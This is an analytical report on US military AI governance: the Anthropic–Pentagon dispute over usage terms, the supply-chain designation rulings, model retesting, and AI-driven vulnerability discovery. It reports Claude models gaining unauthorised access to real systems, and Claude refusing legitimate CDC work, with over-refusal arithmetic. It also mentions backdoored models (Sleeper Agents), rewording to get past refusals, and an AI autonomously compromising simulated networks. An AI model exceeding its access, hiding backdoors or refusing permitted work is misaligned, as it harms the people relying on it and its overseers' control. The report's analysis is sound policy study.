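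U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) separately requires the Department to set security standards for contractors that develop, store or host its AI, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The Department must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow development. Basumallik and colleagues expect officials to favour speed. They cite Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, in which he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

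According to Lawfare, an American site on national-security law, the Department and Congress agree more on AI security than on other safety measures, because Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI. That agreement gives these two provisions a better chance than most, but they still depend on standards the Department writes for itself.

The act also requires a common method for assessing the Department's AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and officials must apply it to every major system by January 2028. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven and GenAI.mil qualify, but a targeting model with 400 operators would not, even though its mistakes could kill people. By 2028 the Department will probably have replaced many of the models it was using when Congress passed the act.

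Congress may add to these rules in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft would create a programme to report and track AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Department. If one brigade found that its detector missed launchers in snow, other users of the same model could learn of it before their own detectors failed. The draft also calls for faster deployment of new models and for "rapid revalidation" of AI that influences the use of force.

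The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate version sets much more detailed rules for autonomous weapons, while the House version would mostly leave the Department to write its own within a year. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Negotiations were still under way when Huber (2026) discussed them on 28 November in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

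Britain puts more of its rules in one document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers office software as well as weapons, from first planning to disposal, and requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its AI. Project teams must assess the risks and refer the more serious ones to senior officials. An American drone with an AI model may need an authority to operate, a safety review and a separate decision under Directive 3000.09. A single document makes gaps between rules less likely, but there is no public evidence that British systems fail less often as a result.

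### Replacing a model instead of patching it

A programmer who fixes ordinary code can read the changed lines and work out what else they affect. Retraining a detector to stop it mistaking buses for launchers changes parameters that it also uses to recognise lorries and tanks, and nobody can tell from their new values what else it now does differently.

A new model can be better on average than the one it replaces and still fail on inputs the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old model makes 500 mistakes on a test of 10,000 pictures and the new one makes 400. If 250 of those mistakes are common to both, the new model has corrected 250 old mistakes and introduced 150 new ones. A crew that has learned where the old model fails won't know about the new mistakes.

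Failure-free trials of the old model therefore don't count towards a bound on the new one's failure rate. Engineers also can't keep reusing the same test. If they submit ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each version has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one of them passes is about 40% if their results are independent. If the engineers report only the version that passed, the buyer will think it is more reliable than it is. The buyer can prevent this by using fresh pictures for each test and asking how many versions failed.

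Retraining on pictures from the battlefield keeps a model up to date, but it gives the enemy a way to influence training. An enemy could leave plywood launchers in a field for months, until the other side labels them as decoys and teaches its model to ignore them. The enemy could then park real launchers there. The National Academies committee considers this an inherent trade-off, and adds that keeping training data on a separate network makes tampering harder but slows updates.

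While commanders wait for a new model, they can reinstall the previous version, require a second sensor to confirm each target, or stop using the detector in towns. Like restarting a Patriot every few hours, these measures make the flaw less dangerous without removing it. They work only if the crews know about the flaw.

Commercial language models are also hard to test because their suppliers replace them several times a year. Hegseth's January memo set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Thirty days is long enough for automated tests and a short red-team exercise, but hardly for a thorough trial with the staff who will depend on the model's answers. An army that kept the old model longer could test the new one better, but would have to wait for any security improvements.

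### AI that finds software flaws

Retraining and retesting are slow, and AI is speeding up the search for bugs in the code around the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested it on a *range*, a simulated company network for practising attacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

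Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May the Institute reported that a newer version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, modelled on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so the change on the first range could be luck. The success on the second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, is better evidence of improvement.

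The ranges had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that it can take over a weakly defended network once inside, but not that it could do the same to a well-guarded military one. However, GAO's testers took control of weapon systems with simple tools, so some military networks may also be weakly defended.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the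 flaws. The figure was low partly because the discoveries were recent, but it also shows how far finding flaws can get ahead of fixing them.

A well-staffed team can catch up with newly found flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release. Mozilla controls its own code and can update most users' browsers over the internet within days, whereas an army often doesn't control the code its systems run or the connection needed to update them.

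Much less is public about military use of these tools. DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws unknown to the organisers and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. News reports in April 2026 named the National Security Agency, part of the Department, as a user of Mythos Preview, but did not establish how much of the agency's use was defensive. There seem to be no public figures on how many flaws AI has helped to remove from fielded weapons.

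AI can write a repair quickly, but people still have to approve it. Since September 2026, the Pentagon has treated AI-written code as unverified, under an instruction described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-written change to a function that affects safety or security. The precaution is sensible because a bad patch could introduce a new flaw, but it means the number of qualified reviewers limits the speed of repair.

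Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI makes this comparison faster. Suppose a cloud company and an army use the same software library, and a repair for it comes out on day 0. The company installs it on day 3 and the army, after testing, on day 60. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the company is never exposed and the army is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the company is exposed for 1 day and the army for 58, nearly twice as long as before.

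When both sides have such tools, the defender gains most before a system enters service. The defender's engineers have the source code, which an enemy may lack, and can remove flaws without interrupting operations. Once the system is in the field, the attacker gains if repairs take weeks or months, as GAO found they did for some weapons. Isolating the system can delay an exploit, and good monitoring can limit the damage, but neither removes the flaw.

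In the long run, these tools could favour defenders by leaving few old bugs to find. That depends on how fast developers add new ones, and NGC2's more than 40 applications change constantly. A government may also keep a flaw secret to attack others, which leaves its own copies of the software unrepaired. America's rivals face the same difficulties with their own weapons, so slow repair may make attack more attractive to both sides.

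These tools help less with the trained model. A bug-finder can show that a server accepts commands from unauthorized users, and another program can often write the missing check. Automated search can also find wording that redirects a language model or a pattern that hides a truck from an image-recognition model, but the fix is usually a new model, which testers have to test again from the beginning.

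## The dispute over who sets the terms of use

Usually only the supplier can build that new model. Until it does, somebody has to decide which jobs the existing model shouldn't do. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense clashed over whether the company or the government should make that decision. They disagreed partly about how reliable the models are and partly about what a government ought to do even with a reliable one.

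### Four ways to restrict a model

*Usage terms* are contract clauses that govern what a customer may do with a model. A supplier can also restrict use by training the model to refuse certain requests, running a separate filter that monitors requests and answers, or limiting where the model runs.

An officer might ask a model to pick targets for drones that will attack without further human approval. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, the officer gets no targets unless he finds a wording that avoids the refusal. A filter may block the request, or only record it for somebody to read later. If the supplier lets the model run only in a data centre, nobody can install it on the drone. A usage term only makes the request a breach of contract. The model still answers, and the supplier can end the deal if it finds out.

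The limits on military use of Claude Gov were "purely contractual", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed the dispute. Anthropic could not enforce the limits by technical means or see how the Department used the model. A filter gave each request a risk score, but it could not block requests, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

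In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Several people told reporters that the Department would probably still need Anthropic's staff to adapt the models for defence work, because the company trains them to avoid steps that could lead to harm (eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications*). Usage terms alone therefore don't determine which requests a model will answer or refuse.

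### The negotiation up to 27 February 2026

In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's policy for defence users was already looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

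That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On 9 January Hegseth turned the Department's demand into a rule for all AI suppliers. In the AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. But he had also complained in public about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and a person familiar with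 his thinking told Semafor that he meant Anthropic.

Relations worsened with the news that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). When Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not say that it was unsafe or insecure. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

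Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

Amodei replied the day before the deadline that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He offered to help the Department switch to another supplier if it preferred. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation a little over an hour later. *Supply Chain Risk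 Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the Department issued the designation under two laws, and that courts have since struck down one version and upheld the other, which Anthropic is still contesting.

### The supplier's case

Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he described a "basic unpredictability" that developers have not solved. He also raised the problem of oversight, because a large army of drones might have no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot.

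He argued that the company's knowledge of Claude gave it a right to a say in the terms of use. In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

Later events supported his point about unpredictability. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Usage terms offer little protection against such failures, because they bind the people who use a model, and here the models themselves exceeded their authority. If Anthropic did not foresee the incidents, they also weaken his argument, because the company does not understand its models' failure modes well enough to claim the final say on them.

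Some critics think both sides expect too much of these models. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in a December 2025 paper that government agencies should not let generative AI "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon". She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that using it this way would kill noncombatants. She also had little sympathy for AI companies that, she thought, had recognized the limits of their products late.

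Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She thinks the argument over red lines distracts from the main problem, which is that generative AI is "flawed and inaccurate". She says its accuracy is often about 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on the task, so that figure can't be applied to targeting without testing the models on targeting. But she is right that the two exceptions leave out a great deal. She is also concerned about *decision-support systems*, which Anthropic's terms did not forbid. In these systems, a model recommends targets and a person approves them.

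### The Department's case

Hegseth's main argument was about authority. In his post of 27 February he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, makes the same argument more calmly. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but it can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

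Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a limit agreed in advance counts as interference in operations.

The Department's second argument was that commanders can't rely on case-by-case exceptions during operations. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official said in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for the company to answer. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond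 its usage policies. Offering exceptions is more flexible than offering none, but commanders can plan around a fixed rule more easily than around a call whose result they can't predict.

This argument applies better to refusals and filters than to usage terms. A refusal can leave a commander without an answer during a battle, whereas Anthropic's terms could not switch anything off. The terms could still have affected an operation, because officers are supposed to respect their government's contracts, and officials may have feared that Anthropic would end the agreement over a breach.

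### Whether unreliability gives the supplier the last word

Even if everyone agrees that Claude is too unreliable to choose and attack targets by itself, and that nobody should use it for that yet, this doesn't settle who should have the power to forbid it. An aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing may fail and puts a limit in the manual, but an air force decides whether a pilot may exceed that limit in an emergency. To argue that the supplier should decide because the model is unreliable, Anthropic also needs to show that it is a better judge than its customer.

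Each side knew things the other didn't. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and where its own tests had gone wrong. But it couldn't see what the military asked the model, and it did not run or supervise the evaluations the Department and cloud companies carried out before approving each new version. Anthropic could have handed over its test results without holding a veto. Amodei says he offered to work with the Department to make the models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that it did not accept.

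The Department's claim to judge reliability for itself would be stronger if it were investing in testing. It halved its operational test office in 2025, and its latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In his January memorandum, Hegseth listed testing among the possible "blockers" that officials should remove. He claimed that moving too slowly was the greater risk, but did not claim that the models were reliable.

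Anthropic's warning deserves some extra weight because it cost the company money, and suppliers normally have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. But caution can also benefit the company by helping it recruit engineers who care about safety, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

A performance standard could separate the question of reliability from that of trust. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require evidence that an AI system involved in the use of force makes no more errors than trained people do. It also reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. That version would have failed the standard, but a later version that reached 85% in the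 same conditions might pass without anyone renegotiating a contract. A good standard would also have to cover attacks and shared failures, which an average error rate hides.

The evidence supports limiting the use of today's language models in fully autonomous weapons. It also gives Anthropic a good claim to be heard, though a weaker claim to make the final decision. Anthropic can still refuse to sell, as most suppliers can. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Department should simply have cancelled the contract.

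### Surveillance is a different argument

Amodei's objection to mass surveillance hardly depends on Claude making mistakes. He wrote that it is "incompatible with democratic values", and that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. For example, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little by itself, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life.

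The labour required used to limit this. If an analyst needed a day to assemble one person's records, 1,000 analysts would take about 1,000 years to cover America's roughly 260 million adults. Software could remove that limit without any change in the law.

Better models would weaken Anthropic's argument about weapons but strengthen its argument about mass surveillance, because an accurate system for watching everybody is more dangerous to liberty than a clumsy one. The company also raised a reliability concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. That is a reason to build better controls, but the objection of principle would remain even if they worked perfectly.

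According to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), the Department answers that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Both sides can be right if they mean different things by "mass surveillance". Officials may be thinking of intercepting private calls without legal authority, while Amodei was worried about records that anybody can buy. If the Department had no wish to analyse such records in bulk, a narrow ban would have made little practical difference to it, but accepting one would still have conceded that a supplier may restrict lawful uses.

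Knowing how a language model fails does not make a company an authority on civil liberties. Anthropic's claim was closer to conscientious objection, which is easier to defend than a claim to set public policy, provided the government can buy from someone else. If every leading supplier refused the same work, their separate refusals would amount to the veto that Hegseth objected to. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI sought something close to this in an open letter urging their companies to follow Anthropic's example.

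### What the other suppliers accepted

*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reports that by mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards to make their models available on the Department's unclassified systems. Claude was then the only model on its classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Fortune reports that OpenAI and xAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", and that xAI also agreed to some classified work. Press reports give no more detail about Google's and xAI's terms, so their contracts may contain limits that outsiders don't know about.

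The military has since used xAI's Grok in war. Just Security reports that the Department's chief AI officer stated, in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit in June, that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, although many people working in parallel could have spent longer on each.

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published parts of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It believes its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had.

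| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Filters | Scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs and updates its own |
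| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| Supplier's staff | No access to deployed models | Cleared engineers work with the Department |

OpenAI's contract language on autonomous weapons is weaker than its red line. It forbids using the model to direct such weapons only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 already allows a commander to launch a weapon that finds its own targets, so the clause may add little to existing policy. The Department can also rewrite that policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, and that later changes would not loosen it. However, the published passage cites a dated version of the directive only in the sentence about testing, not in the one about human control.

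On 2 March, after publication, OpenAI and the Department strengthened the surveillance clause by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased data, the example Amodei had given. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. Because the clause uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it could still allow an analyst to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

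OpenAI puts more faith in its technical controls. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national-security partnerships, wrote that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language" in a post quoted in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026). She argued that a model available only through the cloud can't be built directly into a weapon. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that must work without a radio link. It would not prevent a model from ranking targets for staff or sending instructions to a drone whose link still works, unless OpenAI's filters caught the request.

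The Department's acceptance of these controls is in tension with its objection to a supplier's veto. OpenAI's filters might block a request, which Anthropic's terms could not do, and OpenAI decides how to update the filters. According to the District Court, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. He was criticising a rival that had just won the work his company had lost, and nobody outside the classified system can check whether the filters do what OpenAI says.

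### Leaving the decision to Congress

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford argues that contracts can't replace public rules. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without oversight from Congress. She also points out that neither company's agreement prohibits the mass surveillance of foreigners, which matters to American allies.

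A practical advantage of her argument is that a new statute would narrow every company's "any lawful use" contract at once, since these contracts allow whatever the law allows. The statute would also meet the Department's demand that accountable officials make the rules, because members of Congress, unlike Amodei, answer to voters.

Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Slotkin's bill would prohibit three uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to Anthropic's two exceptions. It would bar the Department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander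 the final say over what an autonomous weapon does and require detailed records of how people chose targets, Gizmodo reports. In July, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a bill to put human oversight into law.

According to Just Security, none of the senators' bills fully defines meaningful human control. They don't specify how much time or information a person needs for approval to be more than a formality. That omission could matter more than the wording of any ban when strikes happen as quickly as those in which Grok played a part.

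The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in the draft of the annual defence act it adopted in June. The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the Department keep records of how the weapon selects targets. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the Department to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

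A poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found that 75% of Americans want meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force. The alternative in the question was leaving those decisions entirely to AI, so the result doesn't show which rules people would support. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust safeguards in the final act.

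The Senate committee's text would leave much of the original dispute unresolved even if it became law. Fully autonomous weapons would remain lawful once they had passed the required reviews, so an "any lawful use" clause would still cover them and Anthropic's exception would still be stricter than the law. The Arms Control Association notes that the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Congress would have said the least about purchased records, where Amodei thought the law was furthest behind.

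## Whether a supplier's control over its model is a security risk

The Department could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought another company's model. Instead, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department. To justify the designation, he had to show that Anthropic endangered the systems it supplied, not just that it was difficult to negotiate with.

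### The Michael memorandum

The written case for the designation is a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March 2026, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He told the court that his office had taken over such assessments for AI.

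Michael described a risk that grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally questioned how US forces had used Claude. These complaints are about Anthropic's conduct rather than how Claude works, but Michael also made four technical claims, and the court record contains evidence on each. Much of that evidence comes from declarations by two Anthropic executives, who have an interest in the outcome, but the government offered nothing to contradict them.

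His most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed a red line. Anthropic would need a connection to the running model to do that, and it has none. It gives each finished model to the Department or a main contractor, which runs it on systems Anthropic can't access, so the company can't alter the model or shut it down. It also can't see what users ask, so it wouldn't know if anybody had crossed a red line. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still called such interference "reasonably likely". A week later he no longer made the claim, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

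Michael also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", which would work without a connection. A dishonest supplier could train a model to give bad answers after a certain date, much as Anthropic's researchers did in the Sleeper Agents experiments. Michael presented no evidence that Anthropic had done this to Claude Gov. The Department was auditing the Anthropic software it already had, and it did not claim in court to have found anything malicious.

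The District Court gave weight to the tests that each new version of the model undergoes before use. Cloud companies and the Department give the model requests that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Such tests should reveal a strong bias, but they can easily miss a backdoor. The court noted that the government had presented no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government could have cited published research on backdoors, but that research would have applied equally to every other supplier.

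Michael was also concerned about "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". But the parameters of an installed version stay fixed, so time alone doesn't change its responses. It can still become outdated as the enemy's equipment changes, but the supplier doesn't cause that. A new version may well answer differently, but Anthropic can't introduce it unnoticed as a small update, because it has to train a complete replacement, which the Department tests before deciding whether to install.

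Finally, Michael wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Claude is opaque, but so are its rivals, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. Anthropic also does not control the model after delivery. On whether Anthropic was hostile, the Department had earlier granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records identify no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here".

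### Refusals as an operational risk

Most of Michael's technical claims did not survive the litigation, but a simpler concern about Anthropic's restrictions on Claude did. In a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, pointed out that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. The court added that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users "on more than one occasion".

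In the best-documented example, the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The District Court found no evidence that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the repair. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail a commander. They do show that a model can refuse legitimate government work and that the customer may need the supplier's help to fix this. An email in the court record described the problem as "almost resolved", so the repair wasn't immediate, and a unit in combat might not be able to wait.

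If a model wrongly refused only one request in 1,000, a headquarters that made 5,000 requests a day would still get about five wrongful refusals daily. Most would only require staff to reword a question. A refusal in the middle of an automated task could be worse, because staff might not notice it until the result was missing.

Refusals can also protect the customer. If an enemy steals an officer's password, a model that refuses to help design biological weapons will refuse the enemy as well. The Department therefore has reason to keep some refusals, provided it knows what they are.

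The other incident concerned a military operation overseas. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a company that supplies the Department with operational software. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that, according to press reports that Anthropic placed in the record, the operation was the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or its morality. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

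The D.C. Circuit treated the incident as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, and said the incident left the Department uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". But Michael's own memorandum called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing contract. A disagreement about a contract also can't change the answers of a model that is already installed, though it could leave officials unsure whether Anthropic would renew the contract or how it would train the next version. Thayer, who supported the government in court, calls this "operational uncertainty". The concern is reasonable, but a comment by one executive, which his company then disowned, is weak evidence for it.

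### Two laws and two rulings

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth issued two designations on the same day under different laws, and that the challenges to them went to different courts. One designation relied on section 3252, a military procurement law. Anthropic challenged it before Judge Rita Lin in the District Court and also asked her to overturn the broader bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. The other relied on section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges under that act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

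| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | National-security systems | Information technology across the federal government |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
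| Effect on the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks. Congress wrote it because suppliers might introduce counterfeit or malicious code into military networks. A company that states its conditions openly and offers to help its customer switch suppliers does not fit that description. The District Court also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees.

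Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the passage about the press in Michael's memorandum. The size of the penalty also supported this finding, because Hegseth had ordered every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The government conceded that no law allowed this.

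Lin also thought the government's interest in Mythos Preview, Anthropic's bug-finding model, was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. After the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Her inference is strong, because a dishonest supplier could train a bug-finder to overlook the most useful flaws. The evidence is weaker against a concern about refusals, since an agency might use Mythos to check its own software and still not want a model with Anthropic's restrictions in a targeting system.

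The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

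In September the court upheld that designation two to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of the law, when it trains the model to refuse tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on their reading, a supplier's reasons for what it does to its product are irrelevant. RedState quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trains the model and could supply altered versions later.

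Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", meant deceptive or subversive manipulation, because lawyers often read an "or otherwise" at the end of a list of specific acts as covering only acts of a similar kind. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

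The majority's reading makes sense for a commander, because a refusal leaves him without an answer whatever the supplier's motive. As a definition, however, it covers almost every supplier. All the leading developers shape what their models will and won't do, so all of them "manipulate" their models. The National Law Review post gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics firm that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. The definition would also seem to cover OpenAI, whose filters can block the Department's requests. An agency head must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so those two requirements would have to provide most of the limits on the power.

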